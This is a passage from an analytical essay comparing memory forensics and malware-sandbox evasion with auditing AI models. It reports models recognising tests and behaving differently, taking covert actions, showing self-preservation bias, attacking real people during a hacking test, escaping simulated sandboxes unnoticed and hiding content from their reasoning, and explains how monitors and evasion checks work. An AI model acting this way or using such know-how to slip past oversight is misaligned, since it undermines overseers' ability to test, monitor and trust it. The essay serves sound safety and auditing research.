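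At first, the new scanner missed processes that had ended, though the other two scanners found them. The 184 training examples were all running processes, and Windows sets two of the 15 fields to zero when a process ends. The new scanner found the ended processes once the team dropped the rules for those two fields.

The method has some other weaknesses:

- The tests covered only a few of the possible values. Trying every value of one 32-bit field at five seconds each would take over 680 years, so an intruder might find a harmless value that the tests missed.
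- An intruder can add fake records that match the signature, so a match doesn't prove that a process exists.
- The team assumed that the intruder could change any data in the kernel but could not change its existing code.

The method works only if the intruder can't change the operating system's code. Virus signatures had a poor record because a virus writer can rewrite a virus so that it looks different but does the same thing. But the operating system's code determines what form a process record can take, so an intruder who can't change that code has to use a form it accepts.

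Later signatures also used the relations between objects. *SigGraph*, by Lin, Rhee and colleagues, identifies a kernel object by the pointers that connect it to others. Lin's *SigGraph* poster (2011) compares this method with value-based signatures. Both methods found all 88 process records without errors, but for one type of network record, the value-based signature missed 27.9% of the instances while SigGraph missed none.

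### Capturing memory from below the operating system

An examiner can avoid relying on a compromised kernel by copying memory from a lower level. Vömel and Freiling describe Tribble, an expansion card that reads memory directly when someone presses a switch. It suspends the processor while copying, which makes the copy atomic and prevents an intruder's code from running.

Tribble has two published limits. Someone must install the card before the incident, so its designers recommend it mainly for important servers that are likely to be attacked. Hardware cards also can't always read the true contents of memory. In 2007, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that someone could reprogram part of a computer's chipset so that connected devices read different memory contents than the processor does. Several researchers concluded that hardware cards could no longer be fully trusted.

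A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, also works from below the operating system. It can pause a virtual machine and save its memory to a file, as Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues did for their fuzzing tests. This works only if the computer was already running as a virtual machine, and the examiner has to trust the hypervisor instead of the kernel.

### Virtual machine introspection and the semantic gap

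An examiner can also read a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor while the machine is running, a technique called virtual machine introspection. The hypervisor can access every byte but has no ready-made list of processes or files. This difference between the raw data and their meaning is called the semantic gap.

The examiner first has to find the data. Programs use virtual addresses, which the computer translates into physical locations. On the 32-bit Windows systems that Vömel and Freiling describe, the first 10 bits of an address select one of 1,024 entries in a directory. That entry points to a table, where the next 10 bits select one of 1,024 entries, each pointing to a 4-kilobyte page of memory. The last 12 bits give the position within the page. Each process has its own directory, and the processor keeps the location of the current directory in a register.

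The examiner then needs to know what the bytes at that location represent. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues could match raw accesses to named fields because Microsoft publishes files that describe many of its kernel's structures. Introspection tools often find those structures with signature scans, so they can fail in the same ways as the signatures. The tools Antfarm and Lycosid instead monitor the processor register to count the address spaces in use, since each corresponds to a process. But they work only on a live machine, not on a saved copy.

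The gap is much harder to bridge without documentation. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues report that Laika, a program that infers the layout of data structures from memory alone, had a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 35%. Their own process scanner, built from known definitions, had no false positives or false negatives on its test images.

### Activations are easy to capture but hard to interpret

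An auditor who runs a model is in a better position than an examiner with a hypervisor. Other software carries out the model's calculations and can save the activations at any layer, and the model cannot control what that software saves. The auditor can also stop between layers and run the same input again, so capture is atomic almost by default.

An outside auditor who receives activations from a developer's servers has to trust the developer, and a model working as an agent might gain access to the computers it runs on. Repeating a run may also fail to reproduce an incident exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in one artificial test, tiny numerical differences could change whether Claude Opus 4.6 answered with an odd or an even number. Activations saved during the original run are therefore better evidence than a later reconstruction.

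An accurate copy of a model's activations may also be uninformative. The model computes them itself, and training may have arranged them in a misleading way, much as a perfect copy of a computer's memory can contain fake process records.

The semantic gap is wider for a model than for a computer because nobody designed the layout of the model's activations, and another model may use a different layout. The auditor's task is most like Laika's, but Laika searched for structures that programmers had designed.

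### Comparing what a model says with its activations

Auditors already use a form of cross-view comparison when they compare what a model writes, including its reasoning, with what an interpretability tool finds in its activations. If the activations indicate that the model recognised a shortcut as cheating, but its answer presents the result as honest work, auditors have reason to investigate.

A process list should include every process, but a model's output leaves out most of what the model computes, so some mismatch between the output and the computation is expected. Auditors therefore need to focus on omissions that matter and to know how often similar differences occur in ordinary use.

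Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are well suited to this comparison because they put the second view into words. As described earlier, one copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

1. They run text through the model under study, whose weights stay fixed, and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
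2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and summarises what a language model would probably be keeping track of at that point. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This stage typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.
3. The verbalizer then writes its own explanations for new activations, and each one earns the reward −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Reinforcement learning makes explanations with higher rewards more likely.
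4. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*.

The verbalizer receives only the activation, not the original text. This matters for the comparison because a tool that could read the model's answer might just repeat it. But the activation contains information about the text, so the two views are not fully independent.

Bazzani and Mossing tested the comparison on cases with known answers. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B impossible clerical tasks and kept the cases in which it reliably invented a fact or status without admitting it. NLA explanations of the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The method wrongly flagged about 1% of transcripts without an invention. However, the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the tool.

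### What NLAs found in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 calls NLAs "activation oracles", a name other researchers use for a related method. Three of the audit's findings show how to check what an NLA indicates.

The first concerned false reports about tools. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model had meant to mislead the user.

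They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and that this answer outweighed the tool's 492. The NLA explanations did not mention deception until the model was giving the false report. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. As with the process list, timing distinguished a sign of concealment from a more innocent explanation.

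Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the model represented the new language well before switching to it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and then found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. This is the strongest corroboration of the three because the evidence came from outside the model.

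The third finding was that the model often seemed to recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic reported that NLA explanations indicated this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The researchers could not check what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect its belief to see whether the NLA measure responded. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measure, and steering the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested moved it as expected.

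This measure made errors in both directions. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. The researchers sampled only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, so they probably missed the relevant passages.

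The researchers counted a transcript as positive if any of its 50 explanations mentioned a test, so the rate depends on how many explanations they read per transcript. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of falsely mentioning a test, this method would flag about 5% of transcripts. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

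NLAs also helped in an auditing game with a version of the chocolate-loving model. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor uncovered the model's hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with NLAs, compared with less than 3% with other tools. NLAs that read a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual biases but not the motive behind them.

### Errors in the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs make false claims at a substantial rate. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about specific details. In one case, an NLA correctly recognised a text about Korean historical records but named a source the text didn't mention. Claims that recur at several tokens are also more likely to be true, though the researchers measured this only for claims about the text.

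They point out some other limits:

- The verbalizer may add inferences of its own to what the activation contains.
- An NLA may miss information that the model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.
- Reading one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so examining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in its explanations. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model's internal state, so this figure doesn't measure how often NLAs are wrong about a model's reasoning. The explanations were also informative, since a separate AI model given only an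 explanation could choose the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found a roughly flat rate of false claims, so the trend may depend on the model or the measurement method.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true, so an explanation can be useful but unreliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation even if it describes that activation wrongly.

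*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this distinction on one released NLA, using its reconstructor to pick the explanation that best fitted an activation. The reconstructor picked the right explanation over those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but over versions with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the reconstructor may not have been able to tell the right explanation from the altered versions at all. The test covered only facts about the conversation, which should be easier to get right than claims about the model's reasoning.

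The verbalizer can also get no reward for a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An explanation that correctly rules out the last two leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which average to zero. The reconstructor has to give a single answer of length 1, so its expected squared error is 2 with or without the explanation. Lek and colleagues changed the training method to reward such information, which limited the growth in unsupported claims.

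Bazzani and Mossing had another AI model reward true claims in the explanations and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague, which made them harder to fault but less useful. When they used it only briefly at the end, accuracy improved with much less vagueness.

For now, auditors should treat a difference between a model's words and an NLA explanation as a lead to investigate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in an explanation separately, which is also sensible in an audit. An explanation may contain one important true claim among several invented ones, and a good overall reconstruction score doesn't show which claims are true.

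### Finding representations that a behaviour depends on

Even a true explanation may describe something that had no effect on the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviours that arose in ordinary use. The open model Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the function only once in 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

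They then asked an AI agent, which could read activations but was not allowed to change them, to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to NLAs, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, NLA outputs contained an explicit causal connection between the two for only 0.6% of the claims.

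Auditors could adapt the method for building robust signatures to find which representations cause a model's behaviour. They would record which representations are active when the behaviour occurs, as in profiling, and then alter them one at a time to see whether it continues, as in fuzzing. They would then monitor only the representations that the behaviour depends on. The model could not remove one of these without losing the behaviour, at least while its weights stayed the same.

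Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have done something similar on a small scale. They told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, which is evidence that the representation of the reward influenced its choice. Their other experiment, which changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

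The main difficulty is that a model may be able to produce the same behaviour in several ways. In the arithmetic example, Opus 4.6 could get an answer from its own calculation or from the tool. If the tool had worked correctly, both would have given 491. Blocking either one might then have changed nothing, so an auditor who tested them separately could have concluded that neither mattered.

Testing combinations would help, but their number grows quickly. The 72 fields in the Windows study form 2,556 pairs, and 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder would form about 50 million. An attribution graph can narrow the search to features that seem to have contributed to a particular output, but it might miss a backup route that was inactive at the time.

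Training creates a further problem because robust signatures depend on the code that reads a record staying the same. Windows code fixes the form of a process record. In a model with fixed weights, the later layers similarly limit the forms that a representation can take and still have the same effect. But training can change both the representation and the layers that read it, as if an intruder could rewrite both the process record and the kernel. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the search for essential representations after every substantial round of training.

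## Malware and models that behave differently under examination

A memory examiner wants to find out which programs are running on a computer, whereas a malware analyst already has the suspicious program and wants to know what it does. An AI auditor's position is closer to the malware analyst's. But the program may detect that it is running on the analyst's equipment and do nothing harmful there.

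### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis means examining a program's instructions, the text it contains and the system functions it calls, without running it. Packing makes this much harder. A packer compresses a program's code and adds a routine that decompresses it when the program starts, so the file on disk contains little that an analyst can read. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, explain that packers were first used to save disk space. The games industry uses related software against piracy, so a packed program isn't necessarily malicious.

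Dynamic analysis means running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, usually a virtual machine, that records what the program does. Packing is less of an obstacle because the program has to unpack itself to run, but the analyst sees only what it does during that run. Malware authors responded with environment checks. The program checks for an analysis tool, a virtual machine, or a computer with unusually few resources, and behaves harmlessly if it finds signs of one. Some malware waits until the analysis is likely to have ended. Researchers say that a program has a "split personality" if it behaves differently in different environments.

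Schneider and colleagues suggest that "anti-incident response" is a better name than anti-forensics for most of these malware techniques. Malware writers mainly want to evade antivirus programs and intrusion detection for as long as possible, and less often to defeat a later investigation. The team therefore excluded many malware papers from its review. A pre-release safety test has a similar purpose to a malware sandbox, since the tester wants to predict what the model will do, not establish what it did.

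### Comparing behaviour across environments

Analysts can detect malware that behaves differently under examination by running the same program in several environments and comparing the results. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) points out that this requires a reference system in which the program can't detect any analysis tools.

Some differences arise by chance, for example because a server the program contacts was offline during one run. The analyst therefore needs to know how much the program's behaviour varies when the environment stays the same. If *A* and *B* are the sets of actions recorded in two runs, a simple measure of the difference is

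*d* = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is 0 if the runs are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose two runs on an ordinary computer share 45 of 50 recorded actions, so *d* = 0.1, while a sandbox run shares only 5 of 50 with them, so *d* = 0.9. The sandbox has probably affected the program's behaviour. If the two ordinary runs had already differed by 0.8, the analyst could conclude very little.

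In 2008, Chen and colleagues ran 6,900 malicious programs with and without analysis tools, according to Maffia and colleagues. About 40% showed less malicious behaviour under analysis. Debuggers, which analysts use to run a program one step at a time, reduced malicious behaviour in 39% of the programs, while virtual machines did so in only 4%.

Comparison can reveal evasion nobody has seen before, because the analyst doesn't need to know what the program checked. It fails if the program also recognises the reference system, since all the runs will then look equally harmless. It also can't reveal behaviour that depends on something missing from every environment, such as a particular victim's network.

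### Ordinary hardware, false answers and paths not taken

The usual reference system is "bare metal", a physical computer without virtualisation. *MIMOSA* (2021), which tested its own approach to stealthy malware on 1,535 samples, describes several such systems. One of them, BareCloud, runs malware on machines with almost no analysis software and looks for changes to the file system.

Bare-metal analysis is expensive because each run needs its own physical machine, while one computer can host many virtual machines. Analysts also learn less from each bare-metal run. Analysis software inside the malware's operating system provides the most detail but is the easiest for the malware to notice. Moving the software outside that system makes it harder to notice, but it then has to bridge the semantic gap.

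Analysts can also let the malware run its checks and give it false answers. Maffia and colleagues built a tool called Pepper that recognises 53 published evasion techniques. It alters the information the malware receives for 17 of them, mainly those that would otherwise expose the analysis. For example, it can supply a false time to hide the slowdown the analysis causes. In a test on 1,000 samples, programs took 115% longer on average to reach the same point under Pepper, so a three-minute run would take about six and a half minutes.

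Analysts can also explore paths that the program didn't take. The analysis tool saves the program's state just before a decision, lets the program continue, then restores the saved state and forces the opposite decision. This can reveal, for example, what the program would do on a certain date without the analyst having to guess the date. But 20 independent yes-or-no decisions allow about a million combinations. A forced decision can also put the program in a state it could never reach by itself. If the program checks for a missing file and the tool makes it continue as though the file existed, it may crash when it tries to read the file.

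### How common evasion is

Maffia and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs under Pepper, including 9,871 harmless ones for comparison. The main set contained 20,000 malware samples from each year from 2016 to 2020. The share of these samples using at least one of the 53 evasion techniques rose from about 30% to more than 40%. Evasive samples used two techniques on average, and some used more than ten. Four supposed evasion techniques turned out to be common in legitimate software.

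Earlier estimates by Chen, Bayer, Branco, Polino and their colleagues vary enormously, largely because they measured different things.

| Study | Samples | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2008 | 6,900 | Less malicious behaviour under analysis | 40% |
| Bayer and colleagues, 2009 | 901,294 | Techniques aimed at one particular sandbox | 0.03% |
| Branco and colleagues, 2012 | 883 | Techniques against virtual machines | 81.4% |
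| Polino and colleagues, 2017 | 7,006 | Techniques against one type of analysis tool | 15.6% |
| Maffia and colleagues, samples from 2020 | 20,000 | Any of 53 known techniques | Over 40% |

Checks for virtual machines became less common over the five years. Maffia and colleagues suggest this is because companies now run most of their servers as virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would miss valuable targets. Analysts benefited from this shift without causing it, because real computers had come to resemble sandboxes.

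### Making a sandbox look used

Analysts have also tried to make sandboxes resemble real computers. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) divides this history into three stages. Analysts first removed obvious signs of virtualisation, and malware authors turned to differences in timing. Analysts then improved their emulation and used bare metal, and malware authors began to check whether anyone had used the computer. A real computer accumulates browsing history, documents and event logs, whereas analysts often reset a sandbox to a clean state. In one study, these signs of wear distinguished the two with 92.86% accuracy. Analysts responded by ageing their sandboxes artificially.

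Sui and colleagues found that traces left by AI software can also distinguish real computers from sandboxes. They collected 450 of these traces and checked for them in seven sandboxes and on three computers set up for AI work. Twelve were on the computers but in none of the sandboxes. Planting superficial copies of the traces didn't solve the problem, because a simple check of their structure exposed them. Analysts would have to install working AI software and keep it up to date, which takes far more work than malware needs to check for it.

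The sample was only three computers, which the team chose because they had AI software. Many real victims have none, so malware that relied on these traces would stay inactive on their computers. More generally, an evader needs only one difference between the sandbox and a real computer, so the analyst has to remove all of them.

### How well models recognise tests

AI developers have a similar problem with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They gave each model 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it up to five yes-or-no questions about each. The score for a transcript is the share of answers that point to a test:

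P(eval) = (1/*K*) Σ *v*ₖ,

where *K* is the number of questions and *v*ₖ is 1 if the answer points to a test and 0 if not. They summarised the scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

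The measurements depend on which transcripts are used. Differences in which model wrote the real transcripts explained 11.25% of the variance in their scores, though ideally they would explain none. All the models in this part of the study rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. The best questions also differed between models, so a fixed set of questions can underestimate what some models can do.

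This benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. To measure how often models consider this unprompted, developers usually search their written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the safety organisation Apollo Research saw its highest rate so far in Meta's Muse Spark, which mentioned Apollo by name. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

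Internal readings can detect awareness that a model doesn't mention, as they did in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which internal readings indicated unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. The rate of spoken awareness was 0.8%.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined how the two are related in six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a study by Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair differed in whether they told the model that it was talking to a real user or an evaluator. The team averaged the difference in activations:

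*v* = (1/16) Σ (*h*_user − *h*_evaluator).

At the best layer, this direction separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The two groups of prompts also differed in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. The models rarely wrote about being tested, and an AI judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The internal reading also barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. An auditor who relies on the text alone would therefore miss most of what the internal readings pick up.

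### How recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that detecting a test, behaving differently during it, and responding to steering can diverge considerably.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one would expect a model that recognises tests to behave better in them. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the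 stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

A small experiment by an independent researcher fits this result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. This is the malware analyst's comparison method with a single feature of the environment changed. The line revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's plain statement did not. The researcher calls the work very tentative.

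Internal readings tied Mythos 5.2's awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, a higher share than for earlier models. According to cheema, the share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic did not say how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The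 paper recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. Malware analysts rarely face this problem, because malware that suspects a sandbox normally becomes less harmful.

Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test. Behaviour alone can't settle such a dispute, since both explanations predict good behaviour in the test.

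### The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 findings

UK AISI returned to the subject in December 2026 with results from its tests of models before release. These tests mostly concern monitoring, in which one AI system reads another's actions and reasoning to stop harmful actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

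The Chinese news site Phoenix reported the main figures in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026):

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
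- In the least protected of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unnamed newer model managed 32%.
- In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

AISI measured the 45% on a version of the model with its safeguards turned off, using a monitor that saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

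The 96% and Anthropic's 43% measure different things. A model can consider whether it is being tested without the thought affecting any decision, and Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the thought seemed to affect one.

The result on mathematics may matter most to auditors, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without written working can presumably also conclude, without writing it down, that it is being tested. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

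### Suppressing the recognition of a test

If auditors can't stop a model from recognising a test, they may be able to suppress the recognition. Apollo and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. The model took covert actions more often when they removed passages about being evaluated, and less often when they inserted such passages. The two experiments started from different rates of covert action, so only the change within each is informative.

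*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) intervened on the activations of an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, to steer it towards or away from evaluation awareness, and measured the model's bias towards preserving itself.

| Model | Intervention | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Remove reasoning about tests | Covert actions | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| o3 | Insert reasoning about tests | Covert actions | 24.5% | 18.6% |
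| Nemotron 49B | Steer away from awareness | Self-preservation | 56.7% | Nearly unchanged |
| Nemotron 49B | Steer towards awareness | Self-preservation | 56.7% | 39.9% |

Nemotron may have had little evaluation awareness to suppress, which could explain its results. Before steering, only 0.8% of its responses contained words associated with such awareness. Steering towards awareness raised this to 5.2%. Recognising an evaluation can evidently affect this model's answers, even if it had little effect on the original measurement.

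Anthropic has also suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Apollo Research reports that this somewhat increased certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This and the o3 results suggest that ordinary tests made these models look somewhat safer than they were. But removing o3's remarks about a test might also have removed its reasons for behaving well, and suppressing representations may have unintended effects.

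### How far the comparison with malware goes

A malware analyst can copy a program and run it again, but the program may depend on a remote server that has since gone offline. An auditor with white-box access can repeat a model's run much more exactly, apart from the tiny numerical differences mentioned earlier. The auditor can also change one line of the prompt or one direction in the activations while keeping everything else the same.

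Malware analysts have an advantage over AI auditors because an environment check in malware is a specific piece of code that someone wrote. An analyst can find it, then feed it false information or make the program skip it. Pepper works because its developers could list 53 known techniques. Nobody can write a comparable list for a language model, which could recognise a test from an implausible name, an unusually neat moral dilemma or a resemblance to something in its training data.

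Heidari and colleagues also found the distinction between tests and real conversations in versions of the Olmo models that had received only basic training on text. The first round of further training strengthened the distinction, and its direction barely changed after that. So a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone building this in and without having any reason to evade them. This may be part of a general ability to identify kinds of text, which the model also needs for its ordinary work.

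Suppression is riskier than skipping a check in malware because the direction an auditor removes may also help represent that a scenario is fictional or that other people can see what the model is doing. Removing it could make the model less cautious, and the auditor might mistake this side effect for the model's natural behaviour. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could degrade a model's output, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty responses. Like a program forced down an impossible path, the model may end up in a state it would never reach in real use.

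Auditors can partly control for this by repeating the experiment with a random direction *u*. If *R*(*v*) is the rate of misconduct after suppressing the direction for being tested and *R*(*u*) the rate after an equally strong change along *u*, then

*R*(*v*) − *R*(*u*)

is a better estimate of the effect than a comparison with the unaltered model. This removes the effect of disturbing the model in general, but not the effect of other concepts that *v* represents. Auditors also need an independent way to check that the suppression worked. Once they have removed a direction, a probe that reads the same direction will show no awareness even if the model still recognises the test in another way. They could use a different probe, a natural language autoencoder or questions to the model.

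### Realistic tests or internal intervention

The case for realistic tests is that auditors don't need to alter the model or understand its activations. If the model can't distinguish a test from real use, its behaviour in the test should be a good guide to its behaviour in use. The summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) mentions inconsistent data and tool responses as signs of a test, and test designers can fix those. They can also use a benchmark such as EvalDetectBench to measure how recognisable a test is before relying on it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among the company's methods.

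The history of malware sandboxes is a reason to doubt that this will be enough. Each improvement left other differences for malware to detect, and models are getting better at finding such differences. Auditors can make a test more realistic by having the model under test rewrite the last few replies in a real conversation, but Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine messages did not remove the signs of which model had written the original. The most dangerous situations are also hard to make convincing, because in ordinary work a model seldom gets an obvious opportunity to do great harm. Greater realism can be dangerous too, since a test that gives a model access to real systems can affect real people, as AISI's test did in July.

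Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects the results of any black-box test. With white-box access, they could keep using artificial tests and measure how the results change when they suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tools for this as a developer's staff. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from that access, but the o3 experiment supports its argument, because editing the model's reasoning required more than black-box access.

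Nobody yet knows whether suppressing a model's recognition of tests makes it behave as it would in real use. Auditors could check this on everyday behaviour, for which developers have data from both tests and real use. Suppose a model heeds warnings in 90% of real tasks but only 70% of tests. If suppressing recognition raised the test result to about 90%, and a random change of the same strength did not, auditors would have some reason to trust the method for that behaviour. They would have less reason to trust it for dangerous situations that have never occurred in real use, but they would know that it had predicted real behaviour in at least one case.

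## Testing forensic and interpretability tools against adversaries

An auditor who suppresses a model's recognition that it is being tested has to trust the tool used to do so. Forensic examiners also have to trust their software, even though they use it mainly to open files from the suspect. If those files can make the software fail, the suspect can interfere with an examination without being present.

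### Why the examiner's software is a target

A forensic program can't assume that a file follows the rules of its format. If the file breaks those rules, a carelessly written program may crash, omit data or, in the worst case, run code planted in the file. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective*, moxie0 (2021) points out that almost all of the code in Cellebrite's phone-extraction software exists to interpret untrusted data, and that nearly all security vulnerabilities originate in this kind of work. Forensic tools must also handle an unusually large number of formats. The abstract of the DEF CON talk *Breaking Forensics Software* (2007) mentions dozens of file systems, email databases and dense file formats.

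Schneider and colleagues call attacks on forensic tools and processes arguably the most critical kind of anti-forensics. A flaw in a widely used automated tool can affect examinations of many types of device, whereas hiding a file affects one investigation. A vulnerability can also undermine a tool's credibility even if nobody has exploited it.

### Three disclosures and the fixes

In 2007, researchers at the security company iSEC Partners tested two forensic programs, the commercial EnCase and the open-source The Sleuth Kit, by feeding them deliberately corrupted data and watching for failures. According to the abstract of their talk, they found important security flaws within minutes. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues later used a similar method with Windows process records.

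Guidance Software (2007), the maker of EnCase, replied that six months of intensive testing had found only six minor bugs in tens of thousands of test scenarios, and it disputed that any of them were vulnerabilities. It also argued that corrupting a disk in some of these ways would probably make the suspect's own computer unusable. But it promised to test several of the problems and schedule fixes for those it could confirm. A week later, Stamos (2007), writing for iSEC, reported that version 2.09 of The Sleuth Kit had dealt with the problems iSEC had found in it, and that the next version of EnCase would mitigate most of the others, though not iSEC's concerns about the encryption system in the Enterprise edition.

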